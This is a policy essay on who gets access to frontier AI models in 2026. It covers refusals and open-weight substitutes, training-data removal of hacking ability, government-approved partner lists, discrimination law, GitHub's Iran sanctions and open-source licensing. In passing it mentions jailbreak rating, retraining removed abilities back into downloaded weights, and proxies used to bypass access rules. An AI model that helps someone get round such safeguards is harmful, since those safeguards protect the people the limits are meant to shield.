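A refused customer doesn't always need the best model. If a closed model first becomes good enough for a task in January and downloadable models are four months behind, anyone with suitable computers can do the task from about May, so refusal delays the customer by four months at most. If downloadable models can already do the task, refusal causes no delay beyond the trouble of switching. Chip controls can lengthen the wait for customers that need a lot of computing power to run a large model.

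### Leaving an ability out of the model

A developer that releases its model's weights cannot enforce either kind of rule on people who have downloaded them. If it wants to call the model open source, it cannot write such rules into the licence either. The Open Source Initiative's definition, as Mozilla lists it, forbids discrimination against "persons or groups", which rules out customer-category exclusions, and against "fields of endeavor", which rules out use prohibitions. Many developers release weights without meeting this definition, so licences like Meta's can still contain restrictions.

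The developer can instead try to keep a dangerous ability out of the model before release. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit misuse. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still far above its predecessor's 33%.

Moonshot therefore gave up 9.5 points of a possible 57.5-point improvement, or about a sixth. The failure rate doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, but that may matter little to an attacker who can try several times. Much of the remaining ability probably comes from general programming skill, which Moonshot would not want to remove. A skilled user could also try to train the missing knowledge back into the model.

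The removal affects all users, so a hospital's security team loses the same help as a criminal and cannot regain it by presenting credentials, as it could under trusted access. But the safeguard remains in the files after someone downloads them, while a licence gives no such protection against a user who ignores it.

### Refusing when someone else will do it

Some people would refuse a customer even if the customer could replace them the same day. The philosopher Bernard Williams described such a case in 1973. George, a chemist who needs work, is offered a job researching chemical and biological weapons. He objects to the research, but if he declines, a more enthusiastic chemist will take the job and advance the research faster. Williams thought George's own commitments gave him a reason to decline that we miss if we consider only the results.

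Dario Amodei gave a similar reason when he said that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede" to the Pentagon's demands, as PBS reported. This reason can justify a provider's refusal, but it does not make people safer if an agency tracks them with a rival's model instead.

Refusal may also influence other suppliers. OpenAI hastily added its March surveillance limits after a backlash from the public and its own staff, Scientific American reported. Anthropic's refusal had drawn attention to the issue, so it probably contributed to that change. But a source told Axios that the fight was a useful way to set the tone for the Pentagon's negotiations with three other AI companies. The chance that all ten companies refuse is higher than the 11% calculated earlier if one refusal makes others more likely, and lower if the other companies see an opportunity to win the contract.

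A third reason to refuse is to cause a delay, which is more useful if someone acts during it. If attackers have to wait six or seven months before they can download a model with equal cyber capability, defenders can use that time to repair software. This is much of the reasoning behind Project Glasswing. A similar delay would do little about mass surveillance unless legislators used it to change the law.

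### Measuring the effect

Before refusing, a provider could test the customer's task on rival models, including open-weight ones. Anthropic is developing a measure for rating jailbreaks, called "capability gain", that would suit this. It compares what a jailbreak lets someone do with what they could already do using widely available tools, including weaker models. A provider could rate a sale in the same way. If the customer would gain almost nothing over the alternatives, refusing the sale would probably prevent very little harm.

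After a refusal, researchers would need to know how long the customer took to do the same work equally well elsewhere, how much that cost, and whether the replacement made more mistakes. General complaints about a replacement are weak evidence. One US official told Vincent that they could get as much done in 20 minutes with Claude at home as in four hours on government systems. The official attributed the difference to features that GenAI.mil lacked, such as the ability to build agents, so the comparison does not show what the Pentagon lost by giving up Claude.

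Anthropic's ownership rule might allow a cleaner comparison between companies in Singapore whose Chinese parents own slightly less than half of the shares and those whose Chinese parents own slightly more, which Anthropic excludes. If the two groups were equally productive a year later, the excluded companies would have found good substitutes or reached Claude through proxies, and researchers would have to establish which. They would also have to leave out companies that a Chinese parent controls with a minority stake, because Anthropic excludes those too.

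## Who may draw the lines and who is unfairly shut out

Even if a refusal prevents harm, critics may argue that the people who made it had no right to, or that it mainly affected people who would have done nothing wrong. They had made both complaints about AI companies, and in 2026 they also began making them about the US government, which had started to influence who could use a new model.

### A company, an agency, a legislature and a court

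Any of these four bodies can write or settle a rule about access. People affected by the rule can reasonably ask whether its criteria are public, whether anyone will explain a refusal, whether they can appeal, and whether the body is accountable to them. The table applies these tests to one example of each body.

| | Company: Anthropic's policies | Agency: the US Entity List | Legislature: the EU's AI Act | Court: the D.C. Circuit on Anthropic |
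|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Yes, with gaps such as the meaning of "indirectly" owned | A broad standard, plus the names | Yes | The statute and earlier cases |
| Reasons | For the policy, less often for one closed account | A short reason for each addition | An explanatory preamble and public debates | A full opinion and a dissent |
| Appeal | To Anthropic itself | To a committee of government departments | To national courts, against a fine | To the full court, then the Supreme Court |
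| Accountability | Customers can leave | The president answers to US voters | Legislators answer to EU voters | Judges hear only the parties |

The Entity List does better on openness than on appeal. The committee can add a company by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one. Congress has also exempted most export control decisions from the usual court review of agency actions.

A legislature does best overall, but it is slow, and the EU's AI Act leaves out military and national security uses. Courts give the fullest reasons but have to wait for someone to sue. None of the four is accountable to foreigners, who are often the people an exclusion affects. An engineer in Nairobi, for example, can't vote in US or EU elections and has no seat on Anthropic's board.

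Companies are the least accountable of the four, but a customer refused by one company can usually try another. A government can cut a customer off from every supplier at once, so secret criteria are a worse fault in a government's list than in a company's. The difference shrinks when the few leading providers adopt similar rules.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and its twenty customers

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes a classified process for testing models' cyber abilities and a voluntary framework for the most capable models. Under the framework, developers would give the government secure early access for "trusted partners", who would use the models to strengthen cybersecurity. The order expressly does not authorise requiring a licence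 to release a model.

The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency share responsibility for setting up the tests. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, pointed out that the administration had cut the cybersecurity agency by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials.

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department suspended foreigners' access to Anthropic's two newest models. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised the security problem with White House officials that same day, according to PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*. Such speed may suit an emergency, but it left officials no time to hear from the people who would lose access.

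On 26 June, OpenAI opened its GPT-5.6 models, led by GPT-5.6 Sol, first to a small group of trusted partners. It had planned to open them to everyone but limited access at the government's request. ABC News carried a report that the administration had approved the roughly 20 partners and that OpenAI had not named any of them.

OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes the government's role more mildly, referring to a group "whose participation has been shared with the government". Sharing a list is different from asking permission, but OpenAI had just watched the government force Anthropic's models off the market, and keeping a customer to whom an official objected would have been bold.

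OpenAI said in the same announcement that this kind of process should not "become the long-term default". It argued that the restriction kept the best tools from developers, businesses, foreign partners and the people who defend computer networks. It had agreed to the restriction because it thought this was the surest way to a general release within weeks. Sam Altman, its chief executive, told staff much the same in a memo quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI also loses sales when officials limit its customers, but its point about defenders could still be right.

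The general release followed on 9 July, according to Fortune (2026), so the restriction lasted 13 days, a short wait for most customers. But the list failed all four tests. Nobody published the criteria or explained the exclusions, and there was no known way to appeal. An excluded company could not tell whether OpenAI or an official had kept it off the list, so it did not know whom to ask.

### Gold Eagle and the reported White House veto

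On 14 July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. Three days later, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that the administration was deciding which companies could use the newest models. One unnamed source said that Gold Eagle would put the White House in charge of approving them. A source also said that the government would have to explicitly approve each partner for future releases, which left the future of Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak in doubt.

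A White House official denied this, telling CNBC that the government does not approve releases, that companies take part in testing voluntarily, and that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies".

The public documents support the denial as far as Gold Eagle is concerned. The launch announcement (White House, 2026) describes a system for receiving reports of flaws, checking them and getting them fixed, and does not mention choosing who may use a model. The law firm K&L Gates, in *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), treated the order's framework for access to models as a separate matter. But the firm relied on public texts, which would not reveal a private arrangement. McDonald Hopkins' *Gold Eagle Initiative* noted that it was still unclear how the system would work or who could use it.

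The broader claim that officials influence partner lists is more believable, because they had done so with GPT-5.6 three weeks earlier. It is harder to establish that they made this a standing requirement, because CNBC relied on two anonymous people and *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) repeated its account without adding another source.

### A framework that only the participants have read

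The administration finished its voluntary framework in early August and went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other large companies, but did not publish the text. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either phrase. Developers can submit such a model for a government review of up to 30 days before release. Companies that were not part of those discussions did not know which trusted partners would get early access, or whether allied governments could qualify.

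Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, explains why smaller developers had reason to worry about being left out of the framework, even though they would face fewer hurdles. Customers may come to prefer models that seem to have the government's approval, and a small laboratory cannot seek that approval under rules it has not seen.

Critics on the left and right objected. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) complained that the public would not learn the criteria, the partners or the reasoning behind any decision. The left-leaning Center for American Progress argued in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the framework is voluntary in name only, because every developer knows what happened to Anthropic. It imagined the administration secretly giving an advanced model to the Republican National Committee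 before an election while denying it to the Democratic National Committee.

Nobody has shown that officials have used a list to retaliate against a company, but the worry has some basis. When Trump signed the June order, Cato analyst Londoño told PBS that the NSA director's wide discretion could let the government "weaponize" the policy against companies it was fighting, such as Anthropic. In August Judge Lin found that Anthropic's public criticism had been a substantial motive for the government's measures against it. An unpublished list would make it easier for an official to punish a critic, because the company might never find out that it had been refused.

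CBS News reported that the White House had still not released the framework by 10 September. The same month, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described the confusion around the trusted partner programme and called membership perhaps one of the hottest tickets in corporate America. The administration's next agreement, a voluntary accord that Trump and six AI companies signed on 29 September, dealt instead with internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

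Early access still visibly runs through the companies' own programmes. OpenAI offered GPT-6 Astra first to Daybreak organisations in September, with paying customers due to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Anthropic vets customers for its Specialized Access tier jointly with the government, but whether officials can veto customers in the other programmes is not public.

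Some members of Congress want to replace these arrangements with a statute. Nolan reports that Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to oversee advanced models in public view. The Center for American Progress proposes letting a president restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional vote to overturn the decision. That would meet the tests much better than the present system and would still allow quick restrictions if needed.

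### The security case for a list

The main security argument, and the one behind Project Glasswing, is that a staged release gives defenders time to repair software before criminals can use the model. Hadas Gold of CNN reported that some AI companies held back their most advanced models for this purpose without a government order.

The government may also know things that a company does not. Suppose an intelligence agency has learned that foreign hackers are inside a bank's network. Giving the bank a powerful new model would be dangerous, but the agency could not explain its objection without alerting the hackers. If the partner list were published, attackers would also know which 20 organisations to break into.

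These are good reasons to keep some names and evidence secret, but much weaker reasons to hide the general criteria. Anthropic lists publicly the documents and security controls that applicants for its cyber programme need, and attackers gain little from reading the list. The government could likewise publish its standards, the number of organisations it has refused and how long decisions take. Someone with a security clearance who does not work for the officials involved could hear appeals in private.

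Another objection is that a list slows down the country that uses it. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned in June that restricting access to the best American models departed from the strategy for winning the AI race (Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, 2026). A 13-day delay is unlikely to decide that race, but his warning would matter more if reviews became longer or if officials regularly kept whole industries waiting.

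### Blocked requests and blocked people

A use prohibition wrongly blocks some harmless requests, whoever makes them, while a customer-category exclusion blocks every request from harmless people in the excluded category.

Suppose a provider excludes a country where a million people would use its model, and 100 of them would do serious harm. If half of those 100 return through proxies, the exclusion stops 50 harmful people and shuts out 999,900 harmless ones, or about 20,000 for each harmful person stopped. If the model is worth $100 a year to each harmless person, the exclusion is worthwhile only if it prevents about $2 million of damage a year for each person it stops. Harmless people use proxies too, which reduces the loss, but they have to pay a reseller and risk losing their accounts.

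The provider could instead admit all one million people and filter their requests. Under the table's assumptions, each person sends 100 requests a year and the filter wrongly blocks 0.5% of harmless ones.

| | Exclude the million | Admit them and filter |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests blocked in a year | About 100 million | About 500,000 |
| Harmless people with no access | 999,900 | None |
| Average loss for each harmless person | All 100 requests | Half a request |

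On these numbers, the filter harms people in that country far less than the exclusion does. But a use prohibition covers all the provider's customers, and a provider with 300 million users would block 150 million harmless requests a year, more than the exclusion blocks. Someone who only counted blocked requests might therefore prefer the exclusion, even though losing all access is far worse than losing an average of half a request a year. In practice, the provider will filter everyone else's requests anyway, so an exclusion adds to the filter's mistakes instead of replacing them.

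Virologists and security testers face a heavier burden than the average, and OpenAI warned that GPT-5.6's safeguards might stop legitimate work. But those users can at least rephrase a blocked request, appeal or apply for trusted access.

A harmless student in the excluded country has fewer options. An appeal would not help, because the student does live there and the provider has applied its rule correctly.

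### Who bore the cost in June 2026

The June order would have stopped Anthropic's own foreign engineers from using models they had helped to build. Anthropic shut the models off for everybody, so Americans also lost access for two weeks. Access became more unequal on 26 June, when the government let more than 100 US organisations use Mythos 5 again but left those in allied countries waiting.

Businesses lost Fable 5 for nearly 19 days. The model had been on sale for only three days before the order, so few products can have depended on it. The longer-term harm is that foreign customers learned the US government could cut off access to an American model on a Friday evening.

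Allied governments drew that lesson quickly. Axios' *AI+ Government* reported that a major theme of the G7 summit that month was countries' need for "tech sovereignty", so that they do not have to rely on American companies. Their leaders also knew that they could not manage with domestic models alone. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who had signed the order against Anthropic, led talks at the same summit on wider access to advanced models (Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*, 2026).

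A country that leaves allies off a defensive list can also harm itself. A German hospital and an American one may run the same software. If the German security agency cannot use the model to look for flaws, it may miss a flaw that attackers later use against both hospitals.

Researchers in excluded countries face a steadier harm that began long before June. Tests of unofficial resellers suggest that researchers who buy American models from them may unknowingly get answers from a weaker model. They may then publish findings about the wrong model, and other scientists may rely on those findings without knowing how the researchers got access.

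### What discrimination law says about nationality

US law distinguishes citizenship from national origin, the country a person or their ancestors came from. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars most employers from discriminating by national origin, but in 1973 the Supreme Court ruled that refusing to hire non-citizens does not by itself violate that ban.

Congress added a narrower protection in 1986. Employers generally may not reject citizens, refugees, people granted asylum or many permanent residents because of their citizenship status. The law makes an exception where another law, a regulation or a government contract requires the discrimination. Export rules normally give refugees, people granted asylum and permanent residents the same access to controlled technology as citizens, so those rules generally don't justify rejecting these groups.

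The Justice Department relied on this point when it sued SpaceX in August 2023. It accused SpaceX of discouraging refugees and people with asylum from applying for jobs between 2018 and 2022, and of refusing to consider or hire them. According to the department, SpaceX had wrongly claimed that export law allowed it to hire only citizens and permanent residents. The department said that only one of the more than 10,000 people hired had identified himself as having asylum.

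SpaceX challenged the constitutional position of the administrative judges who would hear the case, and a federal judge in Texas halted the proceedings in November 2023. The Trump administration dropped the case in February 2025. No court decided whether SpaceX had discriminated, so the case did not change the law.

A case closer to the problem of checking AI users is that of General Motors, which paid a $365,000 penalty in an April 2023 settlement. According to the Justice Department, the carmaker had combined its export checks with its right-to-work checks and required permanent residents to produce a foreign passport that other staff did not need. A bank that received an order like June's might be tempted to do the same to every employee who used a coding assistant.

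An employer that obeyed the June order could probably cite the exception for discrimination required by law, but one that went further and refused to hire foreigners in case another order arrived would have a much weaker defense.

Customers have less uniform protection than employees. California, where Anthropic and OpenAI are based, forbids businesses from discriminating by citizenship or immigration status against people within the state, except where federal law requires it. Britain's Equality Act counts nationality as part of race and applies to companies that serve the public, with a similar exception for acts that legislation requires. A provider that closed a Londoner's account because of a Russian passport would therefore take a legal risk that it does not take when it refuses a connection from Moscow.

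Anthropic's ownership rule is easier to defend under these laws because it applies to companies whatever their employees' nationality.

### GitHub and Iranian developers

In July 2019, GitHub, a Microsoft-owned service where programmers store and share code, restricted accounts in Iran, Syria and Crimea to comply with US sanctions. Users there could still reach public projects but lost access to their private ones and to paid services.

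GitHub based the restriction on location and said it did not consider nationality. Nat Friedman, its chief executive at the time, said the company understood the law to forbid advance warning, so some developers found their work locked without notice. Restricted users could recover a private project by making it public, but this was little help to developers whose code contained a client's secrets.

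In January 2021 GitHub announced that the US Treasury had licensed it to restore full service in Iran, free and paid. The company said it had spent two years persuading officials that access for developers served American interests, including the free flow of information. Crimea remained restricted, and people on sanctions lists could still lose access anywhere.

The licence in effect replaced a ban on everyone in Iran with a deny list of particular people. This kept out most of the sanctions' intended targets while readmitting ordinary programmers. But those programmers had waited about 18 months and needed a large American company to argue for them, since an Iranian student could not have applied for the licence alone.

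### The open-source norm

Open-source programmers reject both kinds of restriction in their licences. The Open Source Initiative's definition forbids licences from discriminating against people or against fields of endeavour, such as business or genetic research. A licence may remind users to obey export law but may not include export restrictions in its own terms.

This has a practical reason as well as a principled one. A modern program may combine hundreds of components by different authors. If one author banned armies, another banned oil companies and a third banned animal testing, anyone using all three components would have to respect all three bans and check every customer against them.

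Programmers have occasionally tried to break with the norm. In August 2018 a contributor to Lerna, a tool for managing JavaScript projects, changed its licence to exclude Microsoft, Palantir and other organisations that worked with ICE, the US immigration agency. The project reversed the change within days. Another licence, for software that handles the JSON data format, requires people to use the software "for Good, not Evil". The Debian project, which assembles a free operating system, considers that condition incompatible with free software.

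The Open Source Initiative extended the norm to AI in October 2024, with a definition that requires freedom to use a system for any purpose without asking permission. Criminals have the same freedom under this definition as a researcher in Tehran who would benefit from it.

The norm governs licences and does not oblige anyone to provide a service, so a company can release an open-source model and still refuse to run it for an army. GitHub, for example, locked Iranian accounts while hosting thousands of open-source projects. The norm also developed around software that mostly gave any one bad user little extra power to harm others. Its supporters therefore need a further argument to apply it to a model that can break into a well-defended network.

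### When a crude rule may be justified

Defenders of exclusion can answer that companies and states do not have the same claims as individuals. A person refused because of their citizenship can rarely change it and may reasonably feel insulted. A ministry of defence cannot feel insulted and has no right to buy a foreign company's product. A business can sometimes escape the exclusion by selling shares, moving its headquarters or setting up an independent firm.

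This is a good answer for armies and large state-owned companies, but it applies to fewer cases than it seems to, because people work for companies and depend on them. If Anthropic excludes a programmer in Belgrade because their employer is in Moscow, the programmer can regain access at work only by changing jobs. The case for excluding an organisation is stronger if its employees can still use the model privately.

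Defenders can also argue that some harms are serious enough to justify a crude rule. Suppose each of the 100 harmful people in the excluded country has a 1% chance of using the model to start an epidemic. If they act independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. Blocking 50 of them lowers it to about 39%. That 24-percentage-point reduction could easily outweigh the inconvenience to a million people.

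By the same calculation, shutting out the country still leaves a 39% risk, which is too high to accept, so the provider would also need safeguards against the use itself. If those safeguards cut each person's chance to 0.01%, the risk would be about 1% before any exclusion, and shutting out the country would lower it by only another half percentage point.

A crude rule must also target a group that is more dangerous than everyone else. If harmful users are just as common in other countries, excluding one million people from a service with 300 million users removes at most a third of one percent of the harmful users. The June order had this weakness because Americans could have used the same bypass.
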